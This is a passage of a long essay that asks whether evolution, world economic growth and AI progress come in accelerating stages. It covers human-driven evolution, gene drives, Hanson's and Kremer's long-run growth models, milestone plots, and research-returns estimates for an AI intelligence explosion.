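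These results fit an acceleration better than they fit Hawks's explanation for it. At most a third of the selected variants look like new mutations that have been spreading ever since they arose. The others are much older, and selection began to favour them, or favoured them more strongly, when conditions changed. Migration can also speed up adaptation. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* explains that when separate populations mix, useful variants arrive already fairly common and skip the slow early stage of their spread.

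Combinations of variants that people with higher intelligence-test scores tend to have today became more common over 10,000 years, by 0.74 standard deviations. A supporter of the stage model might take this as evidence that culture selected for cleverer brains, but nobody knows what selection was acting on. Akbari and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result. The link with test scores comes from industrial societies, many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of diabetes, and variants linked to brain volume showed no trend.

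### Livestock, germs and fish

People have changed other species faster than they have changed themselves, sometimes on purpose. Farmers have bred from their most productive animals for thousands of years. But some effects of domestication happen without deliberate selection, because an animal that people protect gains little from being wary. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* pooled studies of defences against predators and estimated that these defences reached their lowest level after about 30 generations of domestication. The decline was slower in captive and urban animals.

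People's use of drugs and pesticides has led to the evolution of resistance, the opposite of what they want. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with less competition. Doctors began using methicillin in 1959, and within about two years British hospitals had resistant staphylococci. Insects evolve resistance to insecticides in the same way.

Hunting and fishing can also make the traits that hunters and fishers want rarer. *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) points out that breeders keep the best animals, while hunters and fishers take them and leave the others to reproduce. Ivory poaching has favoured elephants with smaller tusks or none, and trophy hunting has favoured bighorn sheep with smaller horns.

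Hendry, Farrugia and Kinnison (2008) compared more than 3,000 rates of change in wild animals over 1 to 200 generations to find out how typical such cases are. Change was "nearly twice as fast" where humans had caused it, according to the University of Maine's *UMaine Study Indicates Humans Accelerate Trait Change in Animals*. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* gives the ratio as 1.7, but adds that Hendry and colleagues thought most of the change was not genetic. Animals can change in direct response to their surroundings. For example, a fish that gets more food may grow faster and mature earlier with the same genes.

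*Human Predators Outpace Other Agents of Trait Change in the Wild* compared 40 harvested systems with 20 natural ones and 25 that people had disturbed in other ways. Traits in the harvested systems changed more than four times as fast as in the natural ones and about one and a half times as fast as in the other disturbed ones.

It is harder to say how much of this is evolution. Traits in wild fish stocks change about four times as fast as evolutionary models predict, according to *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?*, so direct responses to the environment may account for much of the difference. Pinsky, Eikeset and colleagues (2021) compared cod DNA from before and after decades of intensive fishing, during which the cod began to mature much younger. They found no sign that selection had made any single variant spread rapidly, but many variants could each have become slightly more or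 less common. *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* reports this kind of adaptation in other fish.

The average effect of human disturbance looked smaller with more data. In *The pace of modern life, revisited* (2022), Sarah Sanderson and colleagues expanded the collection to 7,338 rates of change and found only "a small absolute difference" between disturbed and natural populations. Harvested and newly introduced populations still changed faster than others. Pollution produced the fastest change, according to McGill University's *Uncovering the underlying patterns in contemporary evolution* (2022). In one case, a grass became 80 per cent more tolerant of zinc in 26 years.

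Zachary Wood, who worked on the same project, calls the differences "massive" in Marthakis's *Mind the Gap*, saying that rates double or triple and that pollution speeds up evolution tenfold. Both descriptions can be true if a few kinds of disturbance have very large effects and most have little. The comparison may also understate human influence, because climate change now affects most of the supposedly natural populations.

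The collection also leaves out some of the fastest cases. The latest version, which Gorné, Hendry and colleagues describe in *PROCEED v6.1* (2025), has 9,263 records, about 40 per cent of them from fish. It excludes deliberate breeding and contains only animals and plants, so dairy cows and resistant bacteria don't affect the average.

### Choosing the variant in advance

In all these cases, people changed which variants did well but were limited to those that mutation produced. Genome editing removes that limit. In CRISPR editing, a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a DNA sequence the researcher has chosen, and the cell repairs the cut. The repair may disable the gene or, if the researcher supplies a template, insert a chosen sequence.

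The history of one human gene, CCR5, shows the difference between natural selection and deliberate editing. People with two copies of one broken version of the gene are immune to the most common form of HIV. According to Akbari and colleagues, selection raised this version from about 2 to 8 per cent in West Eurasia between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. HIV did not infect people then, so the variant must have spread for some other reason, perhaps because it protected against plague. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose CCR5 gene he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. The edits didn't match the natural variant, and scientists widely condemned the experiment. But he had chosen the gene and the purpose before the children existed, which natural selection cannot do.

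Gene editing lets people choose a variant, and a gene drive also lets them change how often it is inherited. An animal with one copy of an ordinary variant, edited or not, passes it to half of its offspring on average. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell copies the drive into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

If the drive always copies itself, does no harm and spreads among animals that mate at random, the share of gene copies without it is squared in every generation. A share of 99 per cent falls to 98, then 96, then 92, and is below 1 per cent after nine generations. An ordinary variant with the median advantage in Akbari's data would take more than 2,000 generations to spread that far.

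A gene drive can spread while harming its carriers. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) released one into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes that made females with two copies sterile. It reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out. Ordinary selection would have removed a variant like that. Selection still acts on a population with a drive, because any mosquito with a mutation that stops the drive's enzyme from cutting can leave more offspring. Some natural genes also spread by biasing their own inheritance, but in these mosquitoes people chose what would spread and how.

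### Is culture replacing genes?

Wood and the economist Timothy Waring make a broader claim about our own species. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way people inherit adaptations. They compare the two with a formula from animal breeding:

rate of change = h²S/G

Here h² is the share of the variation in a trait that is inherited, S is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, and G is the time between receiving a trait and passing it on. A skill that people pass on after a year would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait that they pass on after 25 years, if h² and S were the same for both. Waring and Wood think h² and S can also be higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners choose whom to copy.

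Waring and Wood divide the shift from genetic to cultural evolution into three stages. First, genes for learning from others evolve until culture can accumulate. Genes and culture then evolve together, as with dairying and lactase persistence. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond. Someone who can't digest milk can take a lactase pill, and a caesarean section can save a mother and baby who would once have died. Waring and Wood estimate that humans recently entered this last stage. Because most of these solutions depend on hospitals, schools and other institutions, they also expect groups to matter increasingly to individual survival, until evolution acts mainly on groups.

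Others doubt that last step. Szathmáry thinks human groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense, and the biologist Stephen Stearns suggests that migration and trade may have stalled it. Waring and Wood reply that a cultural group can last even while its members' genes mix with everyone else's, because newcomers can adopt its customs. That is a fair answer about genes, but people, unlike cells in an animal's body, can belong to several groups at once and can leave them.

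The theory that culture is displacing genes is better developed than the evidence for it. Waring and Wood propose measuring how much of people's traits comes from culture, but they support their estimate of the current stage with examples, not measurements. They acknowledge that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in human traits. Genetic evolution also continues despite caesareans, which relax selection against narrow birth canals, so the variants responsible can become more common.

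Culture can also strengthen selection, as Akbari's Bronze Age results suggest. We can infer little from them about the past century of medicine, when culture may have been solving problems faster than it created them. But *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* suggests that air pollution, microplastics and artificial light may now be imposing new selection.

The steady-process model is therefore wrong about the pace of evolution. Methicillin, zinc mines and livestock farming are products of human minds, and each sped up genetic change in some species. But the increase is far from universal, and it seems small in many wild populations.

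The model's account of the process is much more accurate. Resistance in bacteria and the ability of adults to digest milk evolved through mutation, inheritance and selection, without anyone planning them. Selective breeding is deliberate but works through the same process. Only genome editing and gene drives let people choose the variant or change how it is inherited, and even an edited organism has to survive and reproduce for its genes to last.

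## Whether long-run growth came in stages

If intelligence began a new stage, and perhaps others after it, the breaks might show up in how fast human populations and economies have grown. Estimates of both go back a very long way, but researchers disagree about whether growth jumped from one steady rate to another or sped up continuously.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) argued in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that long-run growth came in jumps. He modelled world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time.

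Most of Hanson's data came from DeLong (1998), who had estimated world product back to a million BC from population figures and a simple assumed link between population growth and output per person. Hanson kept this series from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates he substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points in total. He measured output by how many people it could keep alive at subsistence level, so for most of history his series is in effect a population series.

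Hanson first added four exponentials together. The sum fitted the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history and seemed to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. He therefore tried three exponentials and a formula that allows each change to be sharp or gradual:

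C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one. If a is 1, C is their sum. If a is large, C stays close to whichever is bigger, and growth switches abruptly when y overtakes x. A small a makes the change gradual. Hanson used the formula to combine hunting with farming, then again to combine the result with industry. The best values of a were 2.4 for the first change and 0.094 for the second. He suggests that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. The average error was 1.7 per cent.

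| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 |
| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The top row tracks the size of the largest brain, not world product. Hanson calculated its doubling time of 34 million years from estimates that the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. He acknowledges that this isn't obviously growth in world product, so the 150-fold speed-up from brains to hunters compares two different quantities. The largest brain is also an extreme rather than an average, like Gould's farthest drunkard.

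The hunters' doubling time depends on the two early population estimates and a figure of about 4 million people for 10,000 BC. These fit steady growth quite well, but three estimates can't show what happened in the two million years between them. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, discusses a draft from March 2000 in which the hunter population doubled every 130,000 years. By May, Hanson had changed this to 224,000 years, though the figures for farming and industry barely changed.

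### A forecast in weeks

Hanson then asked what would follow if the next change resembled the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is harder to estimate. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth, the date would be 2072.

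The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. The sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as Hanson's preferred formula, but its speed-ups imply a new doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted both models to data from before 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the change to industry around 2060.

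Hanson issued a substantially revised version in October 2000. In May he had written that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the revised text, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, he softened this to "could see", with a doubling time of two weeks or less. The revised abstract describes the evidence as weak and gives the new doubling time in days.

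In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives a new doubling time of a week to a month, based on speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. But he starts from a doubling time of 15 years, which those speed-ups would shorten to about three weeks to three months. All these forecasts extrapolate from just two changes in world product and one comparison with brains. Karnofsky thinks Hanson's guess is reasonable, but sees no very strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern.

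### More people, more ideas

In the rival account, growth has no separate modes. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the formula tracked real population figures until the 1990s. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) points out that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to intervene.

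An economic explanation for the curve came from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. An idea costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a hundred do. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology should therefore improve at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Kremer also assumes that population rises until people are back near subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, for instance, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually feeds about 3 per cent more people. Population N then also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size:

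dN/dt = c·N²

The hyperbolic case of the growth equation, p = 2, fits Kremer's data surprisingly well. Annual population growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. The population grew by 0.0045 per cent a year in 10,000 BC, when there were roughly 4 million people, and by 2 per cent a year in 1960, when there were 3 billion.

Kremer also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. A larger region could hold more people, so it should have produced more ideas. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The two orders would match by chance 1 time in 24. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. But these regions differed in much besides size, including which plants and animals people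 could domesticate. The model's prediction for the Americas in 1500 is also too low, at about 0.06 people per square kilometre compared with the estimate of 0.36 that Kremer uses.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar model to world product since 10,000 BC. His version includes random shocks, so a plague or an early invention can affect everything after it. He estimated that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power of 0.55, which means an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. That corresponds to p = 1.55, so doubling times still shrink towards zero. In half of his simulations, output becomes infinite by 2047.

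In his plainer account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman interprets the model's infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable and could lead to a boom or a collapse, rather than as a forecast. He also checked how well the model predicted each figure for world product from the earlier ones. The 1820 figure was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern, as Hanson's account requires.

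The two accounts describe different growth curves, but Roodman notes that Hanson's reasoning, followed far enough, also leads to a singularity. If new modes kept arriving, each over a hundred times as fast as the last and lasting for a similar number of doublings, infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

### How many people lived in AD 1

In Hanson's model, the growth rate stayed roughly constant between the spread of farming and the rise of industry, while in Kremer's it was already rising. To tell the accounts apart, we need to know whether the growth rate rose during that period.

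In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the population figures are too poor to show whether long-run growth came in stages. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as long-running hyperbolic growth does.

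Whether population growth appears to accelerate after AD 1 depends heavily on the population estimate for that year, as the appendix to Kremer's paper shows. His main source has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averages about 0.04 per cent a year before AD 1 and 0.06 per cent afterwards, which looks like acceleration. Another set of estimates in the appendix has 300 million people in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. If the population in 10,000 BC was still 4 million, growth slowed from about 0.043 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.035 per cent afterwards.

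Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a reply to Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were very unreliable, but denied that this favours separate stages. A model with three exponentials has more numbers to adjust than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano thinks it fits growth since 1500 badly. The effect of adjustable numbers on fit is also a good reason not to make too much of Hanson's low error, since both of his models have eight. But growth after 1500 also counts against a smooth hyperbola, because the figures Roodman's model failed to predict come from that period.

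In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson uses archaeological evidence to test his prediction that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was well established. Many researchers once thought instead that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had features typical of much later ones. These finds are evidence against a sudden change, but we would also expect gradual change if growth were hyperbolic.

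### Growth since 1950

Recent figures are much more reliable, and they fit neither account well. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's fuller model allows for this, because people in it have fewer children once they are rich enough. World product has also grown more slowly than the hyperbola implies. The four figures since 1990 that Roodman tested were all low compared with his simulations, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the past half-century lags far behind the long-term accelerating trend.

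Hanson's account predicts steady growth within a mode, and he points out that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003. But his preferred formula puts the world in the middle of a slow change to a much faster rate. When the new mode overtakes the old one, the economy's growth rate is the average of the two modes' rates. In 2020 that should have been about 5.5 per cent a year, which would double the economy in 12 or 13 years. The last doubling before 2020 took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

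Total factor productivity, an important part of growth, is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that it tends to rise by a constant amount, not a constant percentage, so its percentage growth gradually falls. This pattern needn't last. Farming lasted for thousands of years before industry, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase in the growth rate, given how much growth has sped up over history.

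### Plots of milestones

Some writers look for acceleration in lists of important events instead. Roodman traces the idea to François Meyer, who in 1947 dated four upswings in human history to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many upswings would occur by about 2180.

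The best-known plot of this kind is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The plot covers events from the origin of life to the computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

But people usually know more about recent events and list them in more detail, which can produce a straight line even if nothing sped up. Suppose one important event has happened every year for the past 10,000 years, and someone making a list includes an event from t years ago with probability 1.3/t. An event from 13 years ago then has a 1 in 10 chance of making the list, and one from 1,300 years ago has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

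| Period | Events that happened | Events on the list | Average gap on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1,000 years ago | 9,000 | 3 | 3,000 years |
| 1,000 to 100 years ago | 900 | 3 | 300 years |
| 100 to 10 years ago | 90 | 3 | 30 years |

The listed events seem to arrive ten times as fast in each period as in the one before, and they would lie roughly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes.

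Critics such as the biologist PZ Myers have accused Kurzweil of choosing events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with a plot of 15 lists of events from different sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which show much the same trend. This makes it unlikely that Kurzweil picked events to fit the trend, but people who make lists at about the same time can share a bias, so their agreement can't rule one out. The writer Kevin Kelly adds that in a plot like this, the climax always falls on the date when someone draws it, so a historian in 1900 could have concluded that the climax was due in 1900.

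The physicist Theodore Modis had used 13 such lists in 2002 to reach a very different conclusion. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that importance was the complexity a milestone added multiplied by the time until the next one. Milestones that are close together must then add more complexity. Modis found that the totals fitted an S-curve better than an exponential, and that the pace of change had already peaked. An S-curve follows the equation

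dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is a ceiling. While x is small, growth is almost exponential. It is fastest in absolute terms at half of K, then slows and levels off. At a tenth of the ceiling, x still grows 90 per cent as fast as it would without one, so early data are a poor guide to where the ceiling is. Modis's forecast also depends on the same kind of lists as Kurzweil's. If their authors listed recent events too finely, his method would exaggerate how much complexity recent events had added.

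The social scientist Andrey Korotayev later fitted hyperbolas to the milestones that Modis and Kurzweil had used and to a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The curves reached infinity in 2029 and 2027 respectively, close to von Foerster's date. Korotayev interprets this as a turning point after which change will slow down. But Kelly's objection applies too, since everyone involved was working within a few decades of those dates.

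Data on population and output avoid this problem, because nobody has to decide which events count. Hanson still had to choose a reference date for one of his graphs, which shows time in years before 2050. He therefore added another that compares the growth rate with the size of the economy and needs no such date.

### Intelligence as the cause

These curves can't show whether intelligence caused the acceleration. The first farmers had brains much like ours, so a change in the brain can't explain why industrial economies grew so much faster than farming ones. In Kremer's model, each person is as inventive as their ancestors were, and growth speeds up because there are more people to have ideas. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's account, a search of constant strength can produce designs faster and faster.

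Hanson suggests that industry depends on how people share knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that the new mode of growth came from networks of specialists who publish their findings.

A comparison with other animals gives the stage model some support. As Kremer notes, standard models of animal populations predict exponential growth when food is plentiful and slower growth as it runs short. The human growth rate has instead risen with population, at least in recent centuries. One plausible reason is that humans have ideas that anyone can copy, which requires intelligence, or at least the ability to learn from others. But Garfinkel thinks Kremer overstates how much innovation contributed before modern times. If farmers multiplied mainly by clearing more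 land, for example, the population could have grown just as much with few new ideas.

The earliest change, when human ancestors began to accumulate knowledge, matters most to the stage model, but the record is weakest there. Hanson has to switch from measuring brains to measuring world product at that point, and he has no population figure between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC. His data would therefore look the same whether language appeared 500,000 or 50,000 years ago.

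## Whether intelligence that improves itself would start another stage

Yudkowsky expects an AI able to redesign its own software to bring a sharper break than any so far, because no level of its design would be off limits to change. Writing and science helped people use their brains better but hardly altered the brain itself.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good similarly reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that people who gained from farming, science or computers could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could run on more computers and improve its own program, so each gain could help produce the next.

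Whether the gains compound depends on how much each one adds to the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes less than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. At the same average, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not come out after a delay. The speed of AI self-improvement also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, and rewriting a program takes much less time than building a chip factory.

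The comparison is loose, as Yudkowsky had already acknowledged in his 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Uranium atoms keep splitting in the same way, but a program can apply each improvement only once, so an AI would have to keep finding new ones.

### Hanson's reply

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's original argument. He pointed out that if changes to the search process matter most, as Yudkowsky argued, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and least with everything else. But in Hanson's estimates, growth sped up by a similar factor with the first humans, farming and industry, so the arrival of human culture doesn't stand out.

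Hanson also doubted that writing and science caused the two later changes. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He thought it more likely that farming began once people had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place.

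*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argues instead that farming mattered mainly because of what it led to. Settled farmers traded repeatedly, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed specialists who could spend their lives on one subject. Yudkowsky doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought before they could write it down, so on this view population is a poor measure of progress.

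Hanson's objection depends most on his speed-up for the first humans, which is his weakest figure because it compares brain size with population. But Yudkowsky offers no better measurement. If accumulated thought is what counts and nobody can measure it, it is hard to say what historical evidence would prove the theory wrong.

Hanson's other objection was that an AI able to rewrite itself might not know which changes would help. This seems right but incomplete. A person who could rewire their own neurons would have little idea where to start, and the *E. coli* that lost DNA repair changed how they evolved without improving it in the long run. But a developer, human or AI, can copy a program, change the copy, test it and delete it if it does worse. This takes less knowledge than choosing the right change the first time, though it also takes time and computing power, and the tests may miss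 some of the damage.

### When progress would accelerate

Each improvement can add to the research effort, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Economists often describe the balance with this equation:

dS/dt = k·E^λ·S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, such as how much useful work a program does on a given computer, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, and k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

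As long as people do the research, effort grows mainly when companies hire more of them. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as good might then do twice as much research, so E would be proportional to S. Putting this into the equation gives

dS/dt = c·S^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation from earlier, with p = 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is more than 1.

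In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a ratio of about 1.39. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how fast better software has recently cut the computing needed for training. Each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows what would happen if λ were 0.7 and β were 1.

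| Doubling of software | Months if λ/β = 1.39 | Months if λ/β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 24 |
| All nine together | 17 | 107 |

With the higher ratio, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula reaches infinity after 19. With the lower ratio, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the ratio were exactly 1, every doubling would take 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push the ratio below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how much progress could happen first.

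The value of 1.40 for λ looks too high to me. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them would surely duplicate work. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether the ratio is above 1 than on the value of λ.

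### Estimates of the ratio

Most central estimates of the ratio are above 1, but they are uncertain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found a ratio of about 1.25 for software in areas such as computer vision and chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence as inconclusive. The figures of 1.40 and 1.01 are averages from a 2025 study of three areas of AI research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, and the widest is 0.38 to 2.71.

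These studies have to measure research effort indirectly, for example by counting people who have published papers in a field. They also cover years when available computing power was growing fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that needed bigger computers, which would make the ratio look too high. But most of the studies leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the ratio look too low.

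A single ratio also treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it means enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

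In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, which means the ratio for each must be above 1. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only gets more capable, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

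Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but that figure mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. Sustained acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

Tadepalli's model covers the computers that run AI researchers but not those the researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show why this omission could be decisive. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed number of computers caps the amount of useful research, however many AI researchers a company can run. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that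 case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Whether the ceiling is real depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may miss effects that appear only at full size.

### Thought as one bottleneck among many

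The writer Magnus Vinding extends the argument about bottlenecks to technology as a whole by contrasting two models of progress. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver and limit of progress, so the economy might double in months or weeks once AI surpasses people at enough mental tasks. In the second, which Vinding finds more plausible, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many, along with instruments, mines, factories and energy supplies. Growth would then stay close to its recent trend even if AI surpassed people at every mental task.

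Vinding's preferred model also includes self-improvement, but it is spread across a whole economy and goes back centuries. People have long used their latest tools to make the next ones. If all combustion engines had disappeared in 1950, for example, the world would have stopped growing richer, however clever its engineers were. Vinding also points out that human brains seem no larger today than they were 20,000 years ago, while technology has changed enormously.

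This is good evidence that progress can speed up without better brains. It is much weaker evidence about what better brains would do, because no civilisation has ever had them.

The bottlenecks themselves are a stronger argument. Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop, four spent thinking and six building and testing. An AI that made the thinking instant would cut this only to six years. To save more time, it would have to speed up the building or design better tests so that fewer were needed. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep technology from advancing much faster even after AI surpasses people in general. Software research has fewer such delays, although training a large model can take three months or more. So AI progress could accelerate sharply without a similar acceleration in battery development.

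### Whether the human jump predicts another

Chimpanzees and humans separated only a few million years ago, and only humans built cities. Yudkowsky uses this as evidence that modest changes to a mind can have enormous effects. Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. For most of the history of life, the abilities needed to build a civilisation made little difference to which animals left offspring. Once selection began to favour those abilities, it could improve them quickly because it had done so little to improve them before. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should leave fewer large improvements unmade.

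This explanation works only if selection changed at about the right time, and there is little evidence that it did. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size evolved unusually fast on the human branch, but a large brain is not the same as a talent for technology. Developers could also overlook a useful method for years, because they work on what they can measure and what they happen to think of.

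Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the jump to cumulative culture. By Pope's rough count, a brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes more than a billion adjustments in 20 years. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost when the individual dies, and the next generation inherits only slightly altered genes. Human culture passes some of it on. Even if culture saves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

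AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and keep only a small change to the design. Pope concludes that the human jump is no reason to expect a similar one in AI, because AI training lacks the waste that made the human jump possible.

One reader objected that many animals learn from their parents, but none has built a civilisation. Saving some of each lifetime's learning therefore can't be the whole explanation. This fits Morgan and Feldman's view that open-endedness sets human culture apart. Pope's figure of 100,000 also counts adjustments, not useful discoveries, so we can infer little from it about how much faster technology should advance.

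Another reader thought AI might still have a similar jump ahead. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. The language models of the time couldn't keep improving by thinking in this way, and the reader suggested that progress might jump once they could. A third reader saw no reason for that advance to be more sudden than others.

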